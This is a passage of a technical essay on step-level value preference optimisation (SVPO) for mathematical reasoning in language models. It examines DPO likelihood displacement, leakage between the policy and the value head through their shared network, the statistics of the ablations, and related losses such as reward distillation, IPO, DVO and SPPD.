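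Another explanation comes from Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), who prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss would be the same if the KL penalty covered only the answers in the dataset. Each answer contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, t\log t$ to the penalty, where $t$ is its probability relative to the reference policy. This term is smallest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, rather than at $t = 1$. A penalty over every possible answer can't shrink all their probabilities, because they must add up to one, but a penalty over only two answers can shrink both. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for this restricted problem cuts both answers to at most 37% of their probability under the reference policy.

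Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four passes over the data. Among the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first pass, 99.63% became still less probable in each later pass. The win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SVPO makes only one pass, so it may avoid the worst of these declines.

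But SVPO's pairs look unusually vulnerable to displacement, which Razin and colleagues found is worse when the model represents the two answers similarly. To measure this similarity, they add up the hidden states for each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Sibling steps continue the same partial solution and often share much of their wording. In the AlphaMath tree, for example, the rejected step D does the same calculation as step C and then takes a square root. Razin and colleagues had more success filtering out similar pairs than adding a supervised loss, but SVPO can't easily discard its siblings, since beam search has to choose between such steps.

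This leaves the supervised loss, which acts directly on the probability of correct solutions. Chen and colleagues cite *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) as a precedent for including it. In that paper's experiments on GSM8K, the log-probability of preferred solutions fell under plain DPO and rose when the loss included a supervised term. Test accuracy was also higher with the supervised term.

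SVPO's supervised weight of 5 is weaker than it looks, because implementations usually average the supervised loss over tokens, while $u$ sums the log-probabilities of all tokens. For a solution of 300 tokens, the supervised loss would then push each token's log-probability up with a force of $5/300 \approx 0.017$. The DPO loss acts on it with a force of $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.05 at the start. With the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$ from above, the preferred step would keep losing probability until $u$ reached about 1.6, after which the supervised loss would be stronger.

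A higher probability for preferred solutions doesn't guarantee better results either. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding a supervised loss made a mathematics model perform worse, even though it raised the probability of preferred solutions. In the third round of training, their average log-probability was −126 with the loss and −166 without it. The paper concludes that the loss helps mainly when the starting model has not yet learned its fine-tuning data well. SVPO's starting model had already made ten passes over its 27,000 worked solutions, but the search then added about 56,000 correct ones. Chen and colleagues report neither a run without the supervised loss nor the probabilities of preferred steps, so the loss's benefit in SVPO is plausible but unmeasured.

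### Leakage through the shared trunk

As the toy model of the shared trunk showed, the stop-gradient cannot keep policy updates from changing the features that the value head reads.

Small changes to the hidden state can move the head's output a lot. Suppose each of the head's 4,096 weights has a size of 0.02, and an update to the trunk changes every entry of the hidden state by 0.01. If the signs of these changes are random, the head's output before the tanh typically moves by about 0.013. If they all line up with the head's weights, it moves by 0.82. The DPO loss neither encourages nor prevents such an alignment. The policy and the head are also likely to both depend on the features that distinguish a good step from a bad one.

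This is a known problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy and a value function often share a network. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two may need different features. If the policy's loss dominates, value predictions can become inaccurate, and if the value loss dominates, the shared features can become poor for improving the policy. *SAPO* (2026), which also puts a policy and value estimates into one language model, acknowledges that the two losses still interact through the shared parameters.

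In *UniIntervene* (2026), a robotics system, one head estimates value and another uses that estimate to decide when to intervene. The system applies a stop-gradient to the estimate before the second head reads it, so that the second head's loss can't directly corrupt the value estimates. But both heads also read the same hidden state. Unless the system detaches that state too, the second head's loss can still change the features the value estimate depends on.

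SVPO's main defence is to keep training the head on search values throughout the preference stage. During pre-training, the value loss has a weight of 0.01 and the supervised loss a weight of 1. In the preference stage, the weights are 0.25 and 5, so the value loss counts five times as much relative to the supervised loss. If a change in the trunk shifts the head's outputs on the training texts, the value loss pulls them back.

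It cannot correct errors on kinds of text that the search never produced. The search values also describe how the model finished solutions before preference training, so as the policy improves, a head that fits these values perfectly may underestimate the policy's chances of success.

Detaching the hidden state before passing it to the value head would not help, because this only stops the value loss from disturbing the policy. Full protection requires either a frozen trunk, which would severely limit what the policy can learn, or a separate value network, which Richemond and colleagues tested for a related loss.

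### Failures and guards

| Failure | Main guard in SVPO | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $v$ agree but carry no information | Search values, margin loss and DPO loss | Yao and colleagues find collapse when labels can move. In tests by Chen and He, a stop-gradient alone was not enough. |
| $u$ grows without limit | Regularisation term with a finite target | Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO alone has no finite optimum. The published weight sets only a loose limit. |
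| The value head saturates | Moderate margin and search values, helped by the stop-gradient | Chen and colleagues saw worse beam search with a large margin. They did not test the stop-gradient. |
| Preferred texts become less likely | Supervised loss | It helped in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and hurt in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. |
| Policy updates disturb the value head | Continued training on search values | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *SAPO* describe the interference. Chen and colleagues did not measure it in SVPO. |

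## What the experiments show

Chen and colleagues report one experiment that isolates the regularisation term. They trained DeepSeekMath-Base-7B once with the full SVPO loss and once without the term, then counted how many problems each policy solved with greedy decoding, which doesn't use the value head. The model is small and dates from 2024, and its scores are far below what current models reach, so only the difference between the two runs matters here.

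### Removing the term

The GSM8K and MATH test problems are separate from the training questions. The other two tests come from other sources. GaoKao2023 combines problems from the Chinese college entrance exam and two American tests, and OCWCourses contains undergraduate science and engineering problems.

| Test | Problems | Accuracy with the term | Accuracy without | Drop (points) | Standard error of the drop |
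|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 81.7% | 80.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 59.5% | 58.3% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GaoKao2023 | 385 | 47.1% | 46.2% | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| OCWCourses | 272 | 34.2% | 32.1% | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The paper gives no error estimates, so the last column is a rough calculation. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of $n$ problems, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the squared errors of two independent results add. On MATH, each accuracy has an error of about 0.7 points, so the difference has an error of about 1.0 points.

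Accuracy fell on all four tests, but the clearest drop, on MATH, is only 1.2 standard errors. Combined, the tests show about 89 fewer correct answers out of 6,976, with a standard error of 56. That drop is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance.

All four tests compare the same two trained models, and a run that happens to turn out slightly better will tend to do better on all of them. The four drops in accuracy are therefore weaker evidence than four independent results would be. If the term made no difference, accuracy would fall on all four tests one time in sixteen if they were independent, and more often than that here.

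The calculation also overstates the uncertainty in one respect. Both models answered the same problems, so only the problems that one solved and the other failed contribute to the difference. If the models disagreed in this way on 15% of the MATH problems, the standard error would shrink to 0.55 points and the drop would be 2.2 standard errors. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed. Even this comparison would only establish that these two models differ. Retraining with the data in another order produces a slightly different model, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much accuracy varies as a result.

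If the drops are real, they are surprisingly large. The other baselines put them in proportion:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 77.7% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO on complete solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 28.3% |
| SVPO without the term | 80.2% | 58.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 34.2% |

At face value, the term accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of SVPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning. But at the start of training, its gradient on $u$ is 500 times smaller than that of the DPO loss. The term could still have produced this improvement if many pairs reached a $u$ of 5 or more, where its gradient becomes the larger of the two. Otherwise, the improvement attributed to the term is more likely due to chance.

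The evidence also comes from a single base model. SVPO also raised Llama 3's scores, for example from 75.9% to 81.3% on GSM8K, but Chen and colleagues did not train Llama 3 without the stop-gradient term.

### Removing the losses that train the value head

A second ablation removed either the margin loss or the squared error against the search values, then tested the value head with step-level beam search.

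| Loss removed | Beam width $B_1$ | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 85.9% | 64.4% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| None | 3 | 86.5% | 67.2% | 55.3% | 40.8% |
| Margin loss | 1 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 49.6% | 34.9% |
| Margin loss | 3 | 85.2% | 63.7% | 52.2% | 37.5% |
| Squared error | 1 | 83.8% | 60.5% | 52.2% | 30.8% |
| Squared error | 3 | 82.1% | 56.7% | 45.7% | 28.6% |

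These effects are much larger than those of the regularisation term. On MATH with the wide beam, removing the squared error lowers the score by 10.5 points (about eleven standard errors), and removing the margin loss lowers it by 3.5 points (3.7 standard errors). These results also come from single runs, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points.

The wider beam improves accuracy on every test with the full loss, but lowers it on every test without the squared error. Chen and colleagues attribute this to cousins, which only the wider beam has to compare. Comparing siblings requires only the gaps between their values, but comparing cousins requires a common level across the tree. The squared error supplies that level by tying each output to its own search value.

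The margin loss does see some cousins during training, but each pair sets a text on a correct path against one that isn't on such a path. Nothing in that loss trains the head to choose between two partial solutions that both lead to correct answers, which is a choice that beam search often faces. The result can be worse than no search at all. Greedy decoding with the full SVPO model solves 59.5% of MATH, while the wide beam without the squared error solves 56.7%. (The two figures come from different training runs, so their policies may differ as well.)

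This ablation is evidence about the quality of the regularisation term's target. A head trained without search values still orders many pairs correctly, but the size of $v$ then has little connection to the chance of a correct answer, so the policy would be matching an arbitrary scale. The paper gives no beam search results for the model trained without the regularisation term, so we don't know whether the term also affects the head through the shared trunk.

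### Sensitivity to β and γ

Chen and colleagues also trained policies with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They describe accuracy as relatively stable across these values and credit the regularisation term, which they say keeps the policy from moving too far from the reference policy. Their explanation would have more support if accuracy were less stable across the same values without the term, but they report no such runs.

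The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that the matching term is the source of stability. The push and pull on $u$ balance at the same $u$ for every $\beta$, about 4.8 in the earlier example with $v = 0.5$. In log-probability, that is a gap of 4.8 at $\beta = 1$ and 476 at $\beta = 0.01$, so the term allows a hundredfold difference in movement. The supervised loss seems at least as plausible an explanation, since it has a weight of 5 and doesn't contain $\beta$.

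Beam search on MATH did better with a moderate margin $\gamma$ than with a large one or with $\gamma = 0$, where the loss only enforces the right order. Chen and colleagues suggest that a moderate margin makes the head's scores more confident and helps it generalise.

The paper lists training and test problems but no validation set. If the authors chose $\gamma = 0.5$ because it did best on the MATH test, the comparison slightly favors the full method over the ablated versions, whose settings nobody tuned.

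### Missing runs

The experiments don't include a run that keeps the term but removes its stop-gradient. We would probably learn little from such a run at the published weight, because the calculated resting points were almost identical with and without the stop-gradient. A run at a weight of 0.1 or 1 would be more informative.

The paper reports no other values of $\lambda$, apart from the run without the term. A series such as 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would help separate a real effect from chance. If matching the value head improves the policy, accuracy should change consistently as the match gets tighter. It might also peak and then fall, since Monte Carlo targets for cousins conflict with those for siblings.

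Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether $u$ and $v$ end up on a similar scale, which is the stated purpose of the term. Doing so would have required no extra training. They computed both differences for thousands of pairs to see which score ranked them correctly, so plotting one against the other would have been enough.

### Which score ranks unseen pairs better

That ranking test is relevant to whether the value head should be the target. Tree search on 200 questions each from the GSM8K and MATH test sets produced 10,633 new preference pairs, and the test compared how often $u$ and $v$ were positive.

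The implicit reward did better than the full value head on training pairs but did poorly on new pairs, where the value head did better. The paper shows this in a bar chart without exact figures and concludes that the implicit reward overfits easily. The 10,633 pairs are not independent, since each question contributes about 27 on average, but the paper describes a clear gap.

The extra information in the search values can't fully explain why the head is more stable than the policy on new pairs. The head learns from the search values themselves, while the DPO loss uses only the order of each pair. But the chart also includes a head trained with the margin loss and without the squared error, so it gets only the order in the preference stage. This head ranked the training pairs about as easily as the policy did, and it was still more stable on new pairs.

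The result supports placing the stop-gradient on $v$, so that the score that generalises better guides the one that overfits. However, the term acts only on training pairs, where the full head is wrong more often than the implicit reward. When the head misranks a pair, $v$ is negative and the term pulls $u$ below zero, against the DPO loss. This might still help, because a policy that has memorised its pairs is overconfident, and a target that reflects doubt about some of them works somewhat like softened labels. If so, the policy should be more accurate on new pairs with the term than without it, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

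### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the gap arises because implicit rewards depend more on the exact words than explicit rewards do. They compare explicit reward models, which apply a linear head to the final hidden state, with implicit ones, which use the log-ratio. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

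Single-token answers show how this works. A language model has a separate row of weights for each token and multiplies it by the prompt's hidden state to get that token's score. If the hidden states stay fixed and the model learns to prefer "yes" to "no", training changes only the rows for those two tokens. The scores of "sure" and "nope" stay the same, and normalisation scales their probabilities by the same factor, so the implicit reward difference between them stays at exactly zero however long training lasts.

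An explicit head has one set of weights for all answers. Training on the same pair moves these weights in the direction $h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}$, where $h$ is the hidden state after the answer. If the head starts at zero, it ranks "sure" above "nope" whenever

$$(h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}})\cdot(h_{\text{sure}} - h_{\text{nope}}) > 0$$

Suppose the hidden states are $(1, 0.2)$ for "yes", $(-1, 0.1)$ for "no", $(0.8, -0.3)$ for "sure" and $(-0.9, 0)$ for "nope" (these values are invented). The dot product of the "yes" minus "no" difference and the "sure" minus "nope" difference is 3.37, which is positive, so the head ranks the unseen pair correctly. This works because words with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

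In longer answers, the implicit reward can even move the wrong way. Probabilities at each position must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely takes probability from alternatives such as "sure". A paraphrase of the preferred answer consists largely of such alternatives, so it may lose reward, while a paraphrase of the rejected answer may gain it.

Razin and colleagues produced this reversal in a small experiment. They trained reward models on 80 prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with agreement as the preferred answer and disagreement as the rejected one. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy and the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected by chance. The wording may exaggerate the effect, because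 some of the original rejected answers begin with "My judgement" and the paraphrased preferred ones begin with "My response". A model that had learned to penalise the opening word "My" would get these pairs wrong.

Larger tests gave a more mixed picture. The researchers trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each, on 2,000 chat pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset or 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. The table shows average accuracy in ranking pairs:

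| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

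The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When chat models had to judge mathematics and code, the implicit ones scored ten points higher. The paper does not establish why.

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model performs poorly because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it generated no valid routes.

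Razin and colleagues' explanation is plausible for the overfitting in SVPO, and one could test it by rewording the 10,633 pairs. The new pairs in SVPO come from the same datasets and much the same kind of model, which most resembles the fourth row of the table, where the two kinds of reward tied. But SVPO's siblings often differ in a few numbers or operations, which may make its pairs harder and leave more room for memorised wording. Razin and colleagues also scored complete answers with separate models, whereas SVPO's two scores share a trunk. Their third row suggests that the head may not be the more accurate of the two scores on unfamiliar subjects, such as those in OCWCourses. Chen and colleagues compared the scores only on GSM8K and MATH questions.

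### Evidence from 2026

Later work has confirmed the gap in another setting. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward model can tell which of four answers suits a particular request, such as a request for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The answers differ in style rather than correctness. Two of the models tested are published Tülu 3 models with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and picked the best of four answers 39.3% of the time. The DPO model's implicit reward scored 55.4% and 31.1%, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li did not train the two models themselves under matched conditions, so their comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues'.

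Gao and colleagues, who blame training on complete answers alone, dispute that the log-ratio itself is at fault. Their results on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, include an explicit reward model called Q-RM:

| Base model | DPO log-ratio | Explicit (Q-RM) | Log-ratio trained at every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
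| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

When trained at every prefix, the log-ratio matches or beats the explicit model in all four comparisons of average F1 score. ProcessBench solutions are formatted differently from the training data, and ordinary DPO seems to do worse because of this. When the 8-billion-parameter models instead picked the best of several solutions in the familiar format, the three methods scored between 46.7% and 47.3%.

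SVPO's log-ratio overfitted even though it was trained on partial solutions. However, SVPO compares texts only at the ends of steps, and it lacks the length scaling and separate reward model that Gao and colleagues use. Any of these differences could matter. If a better-trained log-ratio can rank steps as well as an explicit value head, the case for using the head as the target depends on how SVPO trains the two scores, and it would have to be made again for a different pair of losses.

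## Matching the implicit reward to a fixed target

SVPO's target changes during training because the value head learns alongside the policy. Several other methods compute the target before they update the policy, so the target is a constant in the loss and doesn't need a stop-gradient. These methods also give the squared error far more weight than SVPO does, which makes them a better test of whether matching works.

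### Reward model distillation

Fisch and colleagues train an explicit reward model $r$ on preference pairs and use it to score the answers in the training data. They then train the policy on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(u - [\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $u$ is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. This is SVPO's regularisation term with a reward difference in place of $v$, and here it is the whole loss. Swapping the two answers flips both signs and leaves the square unchanged, so this stage can use pairs that nobody has labelled. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, because training needs only its scores.

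Their main theorem is that minimising this loss gives the same policy as maximising reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The optimal policy's $u$ equals the reward difference for every pair, so its loss is zero. Any other policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio as the optimal policy between every two answers. Probabilities add up to one, so two policies with identical ratios are the same policy. The proof doesn't depend on how judges choose, so the reward doesn't have to come from a Bradley-Terry model.

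The theorem assumes that the training pairs cover every pair of possible answers to every prompt. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A to D, all equally likely under the reference policy. A and C have a reward of 1, B and D have a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives A and C 36.6% each and B and D 13.4% each. If the data contain only the pairs (A, B) and (C, D), the loss is zero whenever A is 2.7 times as likely as B and C is 2.7 times as likely as D. A policy that writes C or D 99% of the time can satisfy both conditions. Adding the pair (A, C) would also set the ratio of A to C, so a chain of pairs that links all the answers is enough in a case this small.

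Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so distillation, like DPO, can still make both answers in a pair less likely.

### IPO uses the same target for every pair

Fisch and colleagues point out that identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a special case of their loss, in which the preferred answer has reward 1 and the rejected one reward 0, so the target for $u$ is 1 for every pair. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, write IPO's target for the log-ratio gap as $1/(2\lambda)$, which gives the same loss with $\beta = 2\lambda$.

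Giving every pair the same target can make the targets inconsistent. Suppose the data show that summary 2 beats summary 1 and summary 3 beats summary 2. IPO can meet both targets of 1 by placing summary 3 two units above summary 1. If someone adds a comparison in which summary 3 beats summary 1, that pair also gets a target of 1, and IPO can no longer meet all three. The best compromise has gaps of 2/3 between neighbours, so the added evidence for summary 3 reduces its lead over summary 1 from 2 to 4/3. Targets from a reward model can't conflict in this way, because the model gives each summary one number and the differences between those numbers always add up.

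Hu and colleagues raise another objection to DPO and IPO. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference policy was already ideal. They call a policy ideal if its probabilities are proportional to human preferences.

Their proof doesn't cover distillation, because the target varies from pair to pair, but distillation has the same problem. Suppose judges prefer one answer 75% of the time and the reference policy already writes it three times as often as the other. The reward difference between the answers is $\log 3$, so at $\beta = 1$ exact distillation triples the odds from three to one to nine to one. Whether this counts as damage depends on the goal, since someone who wants the model to write the better answer as often as possible would welcome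 it.

### Does distillation beat DPO?

The improvement is small on ordinary preference data. Fisch and colleagues trained policies on the Anthropic Helpfulness dataset and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the policies' answers. One version used a single reward model, and another used an ensemble.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
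| Plain distillation against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Plain distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Plain distillation and DPO tie exactly in their direct comparison. The ensemble leads DPO by 1.6 points in the first comparison, but it would take roughly 7,000 independent test prompts per method for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

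Distillation did better when the preference data were skewed. Fisch and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and relabelled every pair with it, so that they knew the true reward. Under the oracle's labels, the longer summary won in 61% of cases. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, and used the oracle to measure how much each trained policy improved.

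The hardest sets were those where short summaries usually won, because they contradicted the oracle's preference for longer ones. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO ($p < 0.01$), and the ensemble generally did best. Plain distillation did best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that the squared loss itself helps. Fisch and colleagues also tried DPO with an extra KL penalty, which gives $u$ a finite optimum too, but it did no better than the distillation methods. But the test covers only one kind of bias and one small model, PaLM 2-XS.

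### The same loss in other work

Two other groups independently arrived at much the same loss. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applies it repeatedly. In each round, the current policy generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and the policy learns to match the reward differences. The log-ratio compares the new policy with the previous round's policy rather than the original reference policy, and $1/\eta$ replaces $\beta$. The rewards and the previous policy stay fixed within a round.

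A round that fits its targets exactly multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $T$ such rounds, the factor is $e^{T\eta r}$, the same as training once with $\beta = 1/(T\eta)$. Ten rounds at $1/\eta = 1$ can therefore move the policy as far as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, but the later rounds train on answers sampled from the improved policy.

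Gao and colleagues report better results than PPO and DPO when training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on summaries. Their method needs no value function, which PPO uses to reduce noise in its updates. They consider the value function a leftover from robotics-style control problems, where networks start from random weights and the environment may be random.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give theoretical reasons for using fresh answers and numerical rewards. In a simplified setting, they prove that a method limited to answers from the starting model needs about four times as much data to halve its error, while DPO on fresh answers shrinks its error by a constant factor in every round if the rounds are large enough. They also prove that distillation can learn faster than DPO when the rewards are exact, because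 preference labels are partly random. For example, if the true difference in reward between two answers is 0.5, a judge picks the better one 62% of the time. Estimating that difference to within 0.1 takes about 425 independent labels of the same pair, but an exact reward model gives it directly. If the reward model has errors, more data doesn't remove them.

The value-based calibration in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes one change to the target, dividing each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's sampled answers to that prompt. In effect, every prompt gets its own $\beta$. This prevents prompts with a wide spread of rewards from dominating. But a gap of 0.1 on a prompt where the answers score almost alike can then move the policy as much as a gap of 2 on a prompt where they differ widely. If the small gap is mostly noise,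 the division amplifies that noise.

### Fixed targets for single steps

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization* (DVO), apply the squared error to individual steps of a solution. For a step $a$ that leads from the partial solution $s$ to $s'$, the loss is

$$\frac12\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \big[\,V(s') + r(s,a) - V(s)\,\big]\right)^2$$

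The values come from a Monte Carlo tree search that finishes before the policy update. Each step has its own target, the amount by which it raises or lowers the value, so the method doesn't need preference pairs.

Pairwise losses can lower the probability of good steps. DVO in principle avoids this because a step that raises the value has a positive target. Zhang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of correct solutions rose steadily during DVO training but fell under DPO. However, $V(s)$ doesn't cancel in DVO as it does in pairwise losses, so errors in the starting value also affect the loss.

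DVO's derivation uses soft-optimal values, but its search averages the rewards it finds, as SVPO's does. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose a good step that always succeeds or a bad one that always fails. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average is 0 before the step, 1 after the good step and −1 after the bad one.

| Step | Log-ratio from plain averages | Log-ratio from soft-optimal values |
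|---|---|---|
| Good | +10 | +0.69 |
| Bad | −10 | −19.3 |

A log-ratio of +10 is impossible here, because a probability of one half can at most double. The good step's target therefore keeps pushing its probability up, much as a supervised loss would. This may partly explain why correct solutions became more likely. The unreachable target does little harm in this example, since the policy still learns to take the good step almost every time.

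The results are strong for a change of loss. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of search and training, with 10,000 problems per round, and compared DVO with several alternatives, including step-level DPO:

| Model | Test | Start | Step-level DPO | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | GSM8K | 81.4% | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | MATH | 44.4% | 45.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | GSM8K | 74.6% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
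| Llama 3, 8 billion | MATH | 22.5% | 23.3% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | GSM8K | 85.4% | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | MATH | 34.9% | 36.7% | 40.3% |

Assuming the results are independent, DVO's lead over step-level DPO is between 1.9 and 3.7 standard errors in every row. The effect of SVPO's regularisation term didn't reach that range on any test. The comparison isn't quite fair to SVPO, because DVO replaces the whole loss while SVPO's ablation removes only one lightly weighted term.

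DVO did worse when its target values came from a separately trained value model than when they came directly from the search. It also did worse when the search ran for fewer iterations and its values were rougher. SVPO matches the policy to a learned head even though it has search values for the same texts, so it may be using the weaker of two available targets. But a head can smooth out noise in individual search values, and nobody has compared the two within SVPO.

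### A score from one extra token

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a squared error to teach a model to judge its own solutions. After the model writes a complete solution, the method computes the probability that the next token would be a particular one, chosen in advance from the vocabulary's reserved but unused tokens. The log-ratio of that token, times $\beta_v$, is the model's score for its solution. Training moves this score towards 1 if a program marks the final answer correct and towards 0 if it doesn't.

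This avoids two problems that Yang and colleagues see in using the implicit reward of the whole solution. That reward tends to grow in magnitude with length, and wrong solutions are often longer than correct ones. The reward also omits $\beta\log Z(x)$, which doesn't cancel when the loss uses one solution at a time.

For a single rare token, the missing constant is close to zero. The reference model gives the reserved token a probability of about $e^{-23}$. With $\beta_v = 0.1$, a score of 1, which represents complete confidence in a solution, multiplies this by $e^{10}$ to give $e^{-13}$, or about two in a million. The model is therefore still very unlikely to write the token, even at that score. A common word such as "Yes" may not work, because its reference probability can be close to $e^{-9}$, and multiplying that by $e^{10}$ would give a probability above 1.

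In practice, this score is close to a value head, because the method applies the same row of weights to the hidden state after every solution. That row is the reserved token's row in the layer that predicts tokens. The score should therefore avoid the weakness that Razin and colleagues found in implicit rewards, which depend on different weights for different words.

Yang and colleagues added the squared error to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. They also tried mixing the self-score into the reward signal. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy in recognising its correct solutions and its accuracy in recognising its wrong ones. For plain GRPO, they asked the model to judge its solutions.

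| Starting model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, squared error added | Accuracy, self-score also in reward | F1, GRPO | F1, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 30.8% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 41.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 7 billion | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 |

The models became much better at judging their solutions but only slightly better at solving problems. With the squared error alone, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell slightly. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 80.0 on the Qwen2.5 solutions, barely more than the 7-billion-parameter model judging its own solutions. SVPO is meant to improve the policy by matching two scores, and these results give that idea little support. However, LaSeR's score comes after the solution, so the squared error can affect how the model writes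 solutions only through the shared network.

### The value difference as a margin

One can also put a value difference inside the logistic loss. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, train on pairs of alternative next steps with

$$-\log\sigma\big(u - \gamma\,[\,V(s_w) - V(s_l)\,]\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the partial solutions that end in the preferred and the rejected step. A larger value difference demands a larger $u$.

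The sign needs some care, because the lemma from which Yi and colleagues derive this loss has it backwards. The derivation starts from two expressions for the value of taking step $a$:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q^*(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V^*(s)$$

Setting them equal gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} + V^*(s) - V^*(s')$$

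The lemma instead ends with $V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. This is wrong because an unfinished step earns no reward, so $r = 0$, and the lemma would then imply that the best policy avoids steps that raise the value. The loss and a later definition in the same paper have the correct sign, so the error doesn't seem to have affected the method.

A loss built from the lemma would have the opposite behaviour. In one training pair, the model has to evaluate $64^2 - 36^2$. The preferred step correctly finds the sum, 100, and the difference, 28. The rejected step multiplies them and gets 1400 instead of 2800. The steps score 0.934 and 0.258, so the margin is 0.676 at $\gamma = 1$. At the start of training, the correct loss pushes $u$ up with a force of 0.66, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO. With the wrong sign, the force would be 0.34, and it would be weaker for pairs with larger margins.

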